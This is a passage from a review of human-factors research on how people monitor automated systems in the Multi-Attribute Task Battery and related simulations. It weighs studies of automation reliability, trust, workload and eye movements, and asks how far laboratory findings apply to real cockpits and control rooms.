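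The task score rose by 1.06 points for every additional 10 percent of the time that automation was on. The score appears to measure the state of the tasks regardless of who is doing them, so the increase may reflect only that the software was better at a task than a busy pilot, rather than any improvement in the aviators' own work.

Using the automation more did not lower rated workload. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators kept checking the software even when it worked well. They had recorded eye movements that could have been used to test this, but left them out of the analysis. The aviators were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. If people switch automation on when they are struggling, its use will coincide with high workload, which can hide any relief it brings.

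Trust did not predict use either. Aviators who were generally inclined to trust automation gave the software higher trust ratings after the trials, but neither measure was related to how long they left it on. Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone can't predict behaviour. However, each person had only one score for general inclination, and a study of 17 people has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is very strong, about 0.63 or higher. The result rules out a close link between trust and use, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

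Research on eye movements also gives mixed evidence about trust. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) cites an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which harder tracking made people look less at the automated monitoring task and trust the automation less. The drop in trust doesn't fit the explanation that people neglected the gauges because they trusted the software too much.

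Trust may instead affect the order in which people look at the windows. Cui, Sato and colleagues, in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, point out that the percentage of time spent on each window doesn't capture this order. Gaze transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict which window a person will look at next. It is zero for someone who always looks at the windows in the same order, and one bit for someone equally likely to move to either of two other windows. In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) found that people with more trust in the automation's performance moved their eyes less predictably. The correlation doesn't show whether those people missed more failures.

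### Five levels of automation

*Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025) used OpenMATB to vary how much of the work the software did. Forty-five participants went through five six-minute scenarios, from fully manual to fully automatic, in random order. The software was 50, 70 or 99 percent reliable, depending on the participant's group. Tracking error was lower with more automation and with higher reliability. Participants also rated their awareness of the situation higher when the level of automation was higher.

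These results are compatible with the experiments in which reliable software made people worse monitors, because the measure is different. Here, only the automatic tracking could fail, and an on-screen indicator showed when it did, so participants had no hidden failures to catch. Tracking error also depends on how well the software steers when it is in control, so better scores with better software are unsurprising.

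After each scenario, participants said which level of automation they would have chosen. Those whose software kept failing tended to prefer less automation. The aviators, by contrast, used the automation about equally at both reliability levels. But this study covered a much wider range of reliability, and it notified participants of failures on the screen, so they could hardly overlook them.

The published degrees of freedom also suggest that the researchers analysed each person's five scenarios as if they came from five different people. Each person was tested under only one reliability condition, so this would make the evidence for an effect of reliability look stronger than it is.

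### The studies side by side

| Study | Change to the design | Sample and duration | Automation reliability | Measure and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* | One failure per session | 30-minute session | One failure in total | Detection: worse late than early with several tasks |
| Singh and colleagues, 1997 | Gauges in the centre | 12 non-pilots, two hours | 87.5%, or alternating with 56.25% | Detection: worse with constant reliability |
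| Singh and colleagues, 2007 | Longer training | 80 non-pilots, one hour | 87.5%, or alternating with 56.25% | Detection: 41% constant, 59% variable; no effect of training |
| Singh and colleagues, 120 participants | Three constant levels | 120 non-pilots, two sessions of three blocks | Low, moderate or high | Detection: worse at high reliability |
| Ferraro and colleagues, 2018 | Two levels | Three 30-minute trials | 50% or 90% | Monitoring: worse at 90% |
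| Onnasch and colleagues | Alarm only | 65 students, 30 minutes | 68.75% to 93.75% | Detection: 75% down to 51%, not significant; less looking at high reliability |
| Ferraro and Mouloua | Spoken messages | One trial each | Three levels | Monitoring: no difference |
| Mouloua and colleagues, 1993 | Ten manual minutes | 90 minutes | 87.5% | Detection: about 21% better afterwards |
| Jones | Five manual minutes, repeated | 54 undergraduates, four 25-minute sessions | 30%, 60% or 90% | Detection: better during manual control only |
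| *Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* | Five automation levels, announced failures | 45 people, five six-minute scenarios | 50%, 70% or 99% | Tracking error: lower with more and better automation |
| Ranes and colleagues | Participants control the automation | 17 aviators, four five-minute trials | 70% or 90% | Use: about equal at both levels, unrelated to trust |

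### Why the results differ

In the 1993 study, the difference between constant and variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes of automation. The Army aviators' four trials lasted about 20 minutes in all, with breaks between them. The OpenMATB study took half an hour, but the level of automation changed every six minutes. The earlier participants began to miss failures once they had settled into a routine with one unchanging system. People in the two later studies had little time to settle into such a routine.

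When participants have to use the automation, researchers can measure how well they monitor it, but when participants can turn it on and off, the main result is how much they use it. A pilot might leave the automation on for a whole flight and check it every few seconds, or turn it on briefly and forget about it. Participants could therefore use the automation equally at 70 and 90 percent but monitor it worse at 90 percent.

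The way a failure looks on the screen also matters. In the Catholic University design, the warning light comes on only when the software is dealing with a fault, so people learn that they can ignore it. Onnasch and colleagues' alarm required a response, and at the highest reliability it brought students back to the gauges 15 times in ten minutes. In the OpenMATB study, the screen flagged each failure. In the Army's version, lower reliability makes the software slower and less accurate rather than producing separate failures to catch. All of these designs could be labeled "70 percent reliable", but someone who stops checking would miss failures in only some of them.

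Sample size also explains some of the disagreement. The statistics in the 2007 study imply a difference between constant and variable reliability of about 0.86 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. An experiment with 40 people in each group would detect a difference of that size about 97 percent of the time. The chance falls to about 52 percent with 12 in each group, as in 1993, and to about 27 percent with six, as in 1997. Several of the studies that found no effect of reliability or trust had small groups, so they are weak evidence that no effect exists. For the same reason, the small studies that did find an effect may have exaggerated it.

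### Which parts of the 1993 finding have held up

Researchers have most often repeated the finding that people who steer and manage fuel while software handles the gauges miss many of the software's failures. This happened whether the gauges were at the side or in the middle of the screen, and whether people had 30 or 60 minutes of training. It also happened with pilots and when the software failed only once per session.

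Later studies also found an advantage of variable over constant reliability, but with less careful controls. They include the 1997 and 2007 studies and Bagheri and Jamieson's eye-tracking experiment in Toronto, which involved no one from the original group. In the Toronto experiment, only people whose software stayed at 87.5 percent reliability looked at the gauges too rarely. This suggests that high reliability is part of the problem, and that constant reliability alone may not be enough to cause it.

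Later studies have mostly contradicted the claim that the level of constant reliability makes no difference. In the study with 120 people, high reliability led to more missed failures. The 2018 comparison of 50 and 90 percent reliability had a similar result, and the alarm study showed a trend in the same direction. Ferraro and Mouloua's result is the main exception.

Far fewer studies have tested the claim that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do. The single-failure study supports it for a complex display but not for a simple one. In most of the other experiments, participants always had other tasks, so the results can't show how well they would have monitored without them.

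How much variable reliability helps by itself also remains uncertain. A fairer test would give one group software that misses four or five faults in every block, and another group software that alternates between missing two and missing seven. Every participant would then face about the same number of failures, whereas in the 1993 study only the group averages matched.

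## How far results carry over to real supervisory work

Researchers have repeated the 1993 experiment several times, but nearly always on some version of the battery. Repetition shows that an effect is stable on the battery. Whether the effect also occurs in a cockpit or a control room depends on ecological validity, the degree to which people behave in the laboratory task as they do in real work.

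The basic argument for the battery is that participants have to do several things at once, which *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* describes as a feature of most operational systems. Few critics would deny this, but they object to almost everything else, including how the automation fails and who monitors it.

### Failures come too often

In the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, automation that is 87.5 percent reliable gives a participant 12 failures an hour. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) discusses operators whose systems fail about once in 10 million hours of use. The battery's failure rate is 120 million times as high. A pilot who spent 20,000 hours with one such system would have about a 1 in 500 chance of seeing it fail.

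That comparison exaggerates the gap, because automation can cause trouble without breaking down. Gouraud and colleagues attribute a crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France to pilots selecting the wrong units for the descent. The automation followed its settings, and the aircraft descended far more steeply than the pilots expected. Such surprises must be much more common than outright failures, but they are still far less common than failures on the battery.

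Defenders of the battery can reply that frequent failures make it a lenient test, because people who miss failures that come every few minutes should be even more likely to miss rare ones. The experiment with a single failure in 30 minutes is consistent with this argument, as is a study that used a different simulation.

In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) had 73 people supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Thirty-four percent of participants (about 25 people) caught the miss, and 67 percent (about 49) caught the false alarm. With a sample of this size, the true detection rate for the miss could be anywhere from about 23 to 45 percent.

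People who missed the errors came to trust the automation more, while people who detected them trusted it less. An operator who misses the only failure in a shift may therefore end the shift trusting the automation more than before.

Two errors in 40 minutes is three an hour, so even this "near-perfect" automation failed about 30 million times as often as the systems that Gouraud and colleagues discuss. No experimenter can close that gap. The results suggest that frequent failures make people look like better monitors, but they don't show how much better.

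The reply also doesn't apply to the advantage of variable reliability, which depends on participants experiencing the variation. On the battery, an attentive person can notice it within 20 minutes. If reliability alternated between 99.9 and 99.99 percent, with the same 96 faults an hour, the automation would fail about once every ten hours at the lower level and once every hundred hours at the higher. Nobody could notice that difference during a shift, so it could hardly keep anyone alert.

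### Nothing on the screen causes anything else

In a real aircraft, falling oil pressure may explain a rising temperature, and both may be signs of engine failure. On the standard battery, a faulty engine gauge has no effect on the fuel, the steering or the radio. Parasuraman and colleagues deliberately kept the tasks separate. They revised the program so that they could change each task's settings independently, and each task requires its own response.

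The battery's readings are independent of one another, which makes the results easier to interpret but removes much of what a supervisor does. Participants can't work out why something went wrong or use one reading to predict another, and the automation's failures have no cause that they could discover. An experienced operator may learn that a system struggles in certain weather or with certain inputs and watch it more closely then, whereas a participant on the battery can learn only roughly how often the software fails.

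Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that overly narrow definitions of automation failure limit what models of human performance can explain. They distinguish isolated faults in the automation from failures that arise in the larger system around it. In the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, for example, a faulty altimeter gave the automation a false height, so the automatic throttle cut engine power as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The crew had other instruments that contradicted the false reading, whereas someone monitoring the task battery's gauges has no second source to check them against.

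The lack of causal links is at least something that researchers can fix. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, added them to MATB-II for a study with 31 participants:

- The two lights stood for the primary and secondary flight computers. If both failed in succession, the autopilot disengaged and the participant had to steer.
- The autopilot also disengaged when radio messages to other aircraft showed that several were nearby.
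- The four gauges showed the power supply to pumps 1 to 4, and an abnormal reading led to a temporary failure of that pump.

The consequence followed either 2 to 5 seconds or 12 to 15 seconds after its cause, so participants sometimes had to remember a warning while doing other things. The 24-minute session had 12 parts. After each part, the screen went blank and the participant answered 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91. Some were about the current state of the display, such as whether a pump was on. Others were about its meaning or the near future, such as whether the participant expected the autopilot to fail within 15 seconds. On the standard battery, participants would only be able to guess the answer to that last question.

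Participants averaged 4.87 correct answers out of six on each type of question. Guessing alone would give three, so this is the score expected from someone who knew about 62 percent of the answers and guessed the rest. They evidently kept track of a good deal, although the frequent questions must have encouraged them to.

The links between events were less realistic than they sound, because the researchers generated the consequences in advance, in the same event file as their causes. A participant could use a bad power reading to predict a pump failure, but apparently couldn't prevent it by responding quickly. This keeps the task load under the experimenter's control. If missing a warning caused the next problem, people who monitored badly would create more work for themselves, and the experimenter could no longer tell whether high load was a cause of the misses or a result of them.

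Everyone in the study used the linked version, so it can't show whether causal links change how people monitor. The links could help by giving people a reason to look at a gauge before anything goes wrong, but they could also add to the workload. An experiment comparing linked and unlinked tasks, with the same automation failures in both, would settle the question, which critics and defenders have so far mostly argued about.

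### Students with little training and little to lose

Many participants on the battery are students who learn the tasks in an hour or less. Researchers usually respond that pilots have shown the same weakness at monitoring the battery's automation. This gives some support for applying the results to real supervisory work, but only some, because pilots are also beginners at the battery. Expertise in real supervisory work includes knowing which readings matter and when the automation is likely to perform poorly, and pilots have little chance to use that knowledge on the battery.

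Studies of professionals doing simulated versions of their own jobs are better evidence about real supervisory work than studies on the battery. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave 20 experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The controllers performed better with the aid when it worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than they did without it, but the difference was not significant. Gouraud and colleagues cite Metzger and Parasuraman for the finding that operators look less at the raw information when they have automation. Students on the battery who had highly reliable alarms also looked less at the gauges.

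In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that eight crews of three experienced operators in a nuclear power simulator showed little sign of handling faults worse at higher levels of automation. With so few crews, the researchers could detect only large effects. Every scenario included a valve fault, so the operators probably came to expect one. The crews also worked through a checklist with no separate task to distract them. Participants in battery studies monitor best under those conditions, so the result is weak evidence against the battery's main finding. The operators did complain that more automation made it harder to work with the system and keep track of what it was doing.

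Real stakes are harder to reproduce than real expertise. Smith and colleagues deducted money for every second that a gauge, a tank, a radio or the tracking target was outside its proper state, and paid participants for correct answers to the questions. This gave participants a reason to care about the result, but losing a few dollars is far less serious than losing an aircraft.

Higher stakes may not change the pattern of missed failures. If every error matters ten times as much, a glance at the gauges is worth ten times as much, but so is the steering that the person gives up to make it, so the best way to divide attention stays the same. Higher stakes would improve monitoring mainly by making people try harder overall, or by making a missed failure more serious relative to poor steering. The second change is plausible in a cockpit, since a small deviation from course usually matters much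 less than an engine fault.

### Officer cadets on the battery and on the range

A different way to test the battery is to check whether people who do well on it also do well at realistic work. Hilla, Stefani and colleagues (2025) did this with German officer cadets in *Military experience predicts military multitasking better than laboratory measures in officer cadets*. In an earlier study of 25 people, Hilla and colleagues had found that OpenMATB scores predicted performance in a simulated military operation better than a laboratory test with sums and radio messages similar to those in the operation.

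The researchers recruited 40 cadets for the new study, and 36 completed it. In the laboratory, the cadets did the battery's four tasks one at a time and then all together. On another day, they lay on a ledge at a training facility with a modified rifle that fired by compressed air. A tablet showed a grid of targets and non-targets, and a voice or tone confirmed or cancelled each shot. In the harder condition, they also had to solve sums and remember five-element radio messages.

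The researchers compared performance in this exercise with two scores from the battery and with the cadets' length of service. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score perfectly predicted the other, and 0 that it was no help:

| Predictor | Correlation with multitasking in the exercise |
|---|---|
| Change on the battery from single tasks to all four | −0.12 |
| Performance on all four battery tasks together | −0.20 |
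| Years of military service | 0.36 |

The earlier result did not hold up. With a sample of 36, the margin of error around the correlation of −0.20 runs from about −0.50 to 0.14. This range excludes the correlation of about 0.40 that the researchers had planned to detect. The correlation of 0.36 for military service is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.04 to 0.62. Even that value would account for only 13 percent of the variation between cadets.

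The exercise was also a flawed measure of multitasking. The researchers measured multitasking as the change in performance when cadets had to do the additional tasks, but the cadets shot better with those tasks than without them. Hilla and colleagues attribute this to practice, since errors fell as the exercise went on. The cadets shot at only three grids in the simple condition and 16 in the harder one. The "multitasking" score therefore depends partly on how much a cadet improved at shooting, which nobody would expect the battery to predict.

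Hilla and colleagues suggest that experienced soldiers have learned to treat the whole exercise as one familiar task, so they need less general ability to multitask. They conclude that selectors might give more weight to training achievements and less to cognitive tests. This is a reasonable warning for anyone who wants to use the battery to choose personnel.

The study is much weaker evidence against experiments on automation monitoring. The cadets did not supervise any automation, in the laboratory or on the range. More importantly, a correlation across people does not measure the effect of a condition. Suppose that constant automation lowers everyone's detection rate by 30 percentage points, both on the battery and at work. The battery would then predict the effect of automation perfectly, even if the people who monitored best on the battery were only average at work. A high correlation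 would not have proved that the effects of automation carry over either, because people could rank the same in both settings even if automation affected detection differently in each.

### No crew, procedures or ranked alarms

The person at the battery works alone, whereas an airliner has two pilots, with procedures that divide the work between them, and controllers on the ground who may notice a deviation. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, a commentary on Skraaning and Jamieson, Cooke argues for treating automation failures as events in a system of several people and machines, and for studying how the whole system responds.

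A second person could make a large difference. If each of two pilots had a 40 percent chance of noticing a failure and they monitored independently, at least one would notice it 64 percent of the time. But people in the same cockpit are rarely independent, and extra people add little protection when the same problem distracts everyone. Gouraud and colleagues recall the crash of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 whose crew were so occupied with an indicator light that they didn't notice the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

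Researchers can also adapt the battery for crews. For *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback to Drive Adaptive Task Sharing* (2017), Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues built a derived version called the Shared Aviation Task Battery, in which two people see identical screens and divide five tasks between them. They installed it in a fixed-base Airbus A320 simulator. A separate display showed how busy each person was, and a message appeared when one had a high workload and the other a low one. With this display, crews spent less time with an unbalanced workload and shared tasks more appropriately, and their performance on the tasks did not get worse.

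This study shows that the battery can accommodate a crew, but it provides little evidence about how crews monitor automation. It had only six participants, one of whom held a private pilot's licence. Each worked with a partner who was secretly a member of the research team, and the two could pass only the radio task between them. The workload display followed the experimenters' schedule of events rather than measurements of the participants. Putting the tasks in an A320 simulator made the surroundings more realistic, but the gauges and tanks were still those of a laboratory task.

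Aircraft also rank their alerts by urgency and often link them to a checklist, whereas the battery has two lights of equal rank, neither of which signals an automation failure. It therefore has no equivalent of alarms that help operators notice such failures, or of alarms that confuse them. Operators with proper alarms probably do often miss far fewer failures. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, however, the same sensor fault that made the automation push the nose down also set off a series of other alerts. The designers had expected pilots to recognise the problem and follow a known procedure, but the pilots were already trying to make sense of several warnings at once.

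### Other simulations and real flights

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) used a task closer to supervisory control than the battery is. Ninety-six people monitored three automated displays at once, which were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. Everyone worked under both low and high workload while the researchers recorded their eye movements.

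Participants detected fewer failures under high workload, consistent with the 1993 finding that people miss more failures when they have other tasks. They also failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and the later study with near-perfect automation showed a similar difference. In the 1993 experiments on the battery, all the automation's errors were misses, which are harder to detect. The detection rates from those experiments would therefore probably underestimate how often people notice the errors of automation that mostly raises false alarms.

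The results for reliability are harder to reconcile with most later experiments on the battery, which found that people monitored more reliable software less well. Detection stayed much the same across the three displays, possibly because participants spread their attention fairly evenly over them, as their eye movements showed. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people tend to trust a system as a whole rather than judge each part separately.

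Most experiments on the battery automate only one task and give different groups different levels of reliability, so participants form an impression of a single function. A pilot in a cockpit with dozens of automated functions may treat them all alike, giving more attention than necessary to one that works almost perfectly and too little to one that often fails. The battery's findings on reliability may therefore carry over to a system as a whole but not to its individual functions.

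Evidence from pilots raises doubt about another finding. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew an airport approach in a simulator. At intervals, the researchers asked them what they were thinking about. With more automation, pilots who didn't need to interact with the system were more likely to be thinking about something unrelated to the flight. They often didn't use their free time to plan ahead.

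In the 1993 experiments, students who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently. Casner and Schooler's study of pilots suggests that this may not hold outside the laboratory, because a pilot's thoughts can compete with the instruments for attention even when the pilot has no other task. A participant in a short experiment, who knows that the researcher is interested in failures, has much less opportunity for mind-wandering than a pilot on a long, uneventful flight. The comparison is indirect, though, because the pilots reported their thoughts, while the students had to catch failures.

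Incident reports provide evidence from real flights. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis by Mosier and colleagues of reports in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Of the incidents in which the analysts suspected over-reliance on automation, 77 percent involved a probable failure of vigilance. This supports the view that such lapses happen in service, but it doesn't show what percentage of failures pilots miss, because the database doesn't count the flights on which someone noticed a problem in time and never reported it.

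### Mechanisms and rates

The best defence of the battery is that its users want to know what causes people to miss failures, and don't need to predict how often this happens in real work. An artificial task can be better than a real one for finding causes, because an experimenter can change one demand at a time. When a cockpit gets busier, the weather, the radio traffic and the phase of flight usually change as well. Parasuraman's group favoured control over realism in 1992 for this reason.

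Artificiality also matters less when the battery is used to test a general theory. The claim that competing tasks draw attention away from automation is about people rather than aircraft, so it should hold for a student monitoring a simulated engine. If it didn't, that result would count against the theory.

This defence is sound, but it justifies only conclusions about the direction of an effect when other things are equal. They may not be equal at work, where a real mechanism can make little difference to safety because a checklist, a second pilot or a well-designed alarm compensates for it. Smith and colleagues, whose version of the battery was more realistic than most, still advise care in applying their findings to other kinds of work.

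Nobody has a rule for converting missed failures on the battery into missed failures in a cockpit. Engineers who test a small model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel do have such a rule, so they can use the forces on the model to calculate the forces on the full-sized aircraft.

A rule for converting detection rates from the battery to real work would have to account for many differences, including how long failures last. Someone who glances at the gauges every 30 seconds catches at most a third of the battery's 10-second failures. If faults at work last a minute, the same person with the same habits could catch all of them, which would triple the detection rate. The rate would also depend on how visible the faults are, how many instruments there are and how large the crew is.

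Different conclusions therefore need different evidence:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs beyond a result on the battery |
|---|---|
| Competing tasks make people more likely to miss automation failures | Signs of the same direction in other settings, which Foroughi and colleagues provide |
| More reliable automation gets less attention | Tests with several automated functions at once |
| A period of manual control would improve monitoring at work | A trial in the actual job, including the cost of the extra work |
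| A person who scores well would make a good operator | A correlation with performance in the job |
| Operators will miss a certain percentage of failures | Representative operators, failures, displays and working conditions |

A designer often needs to know the size of an effect as well as its direction. Suppose one system fails once in 1,000 hours and its operators miss 30 percent of the failures. A more reliable system fails once in 10,000 hours, but its operators are less watchful and miss 60 percent. In 100,000 hours, the first system produces 30 missed failures and the second produces six. If the failures are equally serious, the more reliable system is safer even though its operators monitor it less well. Experiments with the battery can help explain why monitoring gets worse, but the designer needs figures from the real job to judge whether the decline outweighs the gain in reliability.
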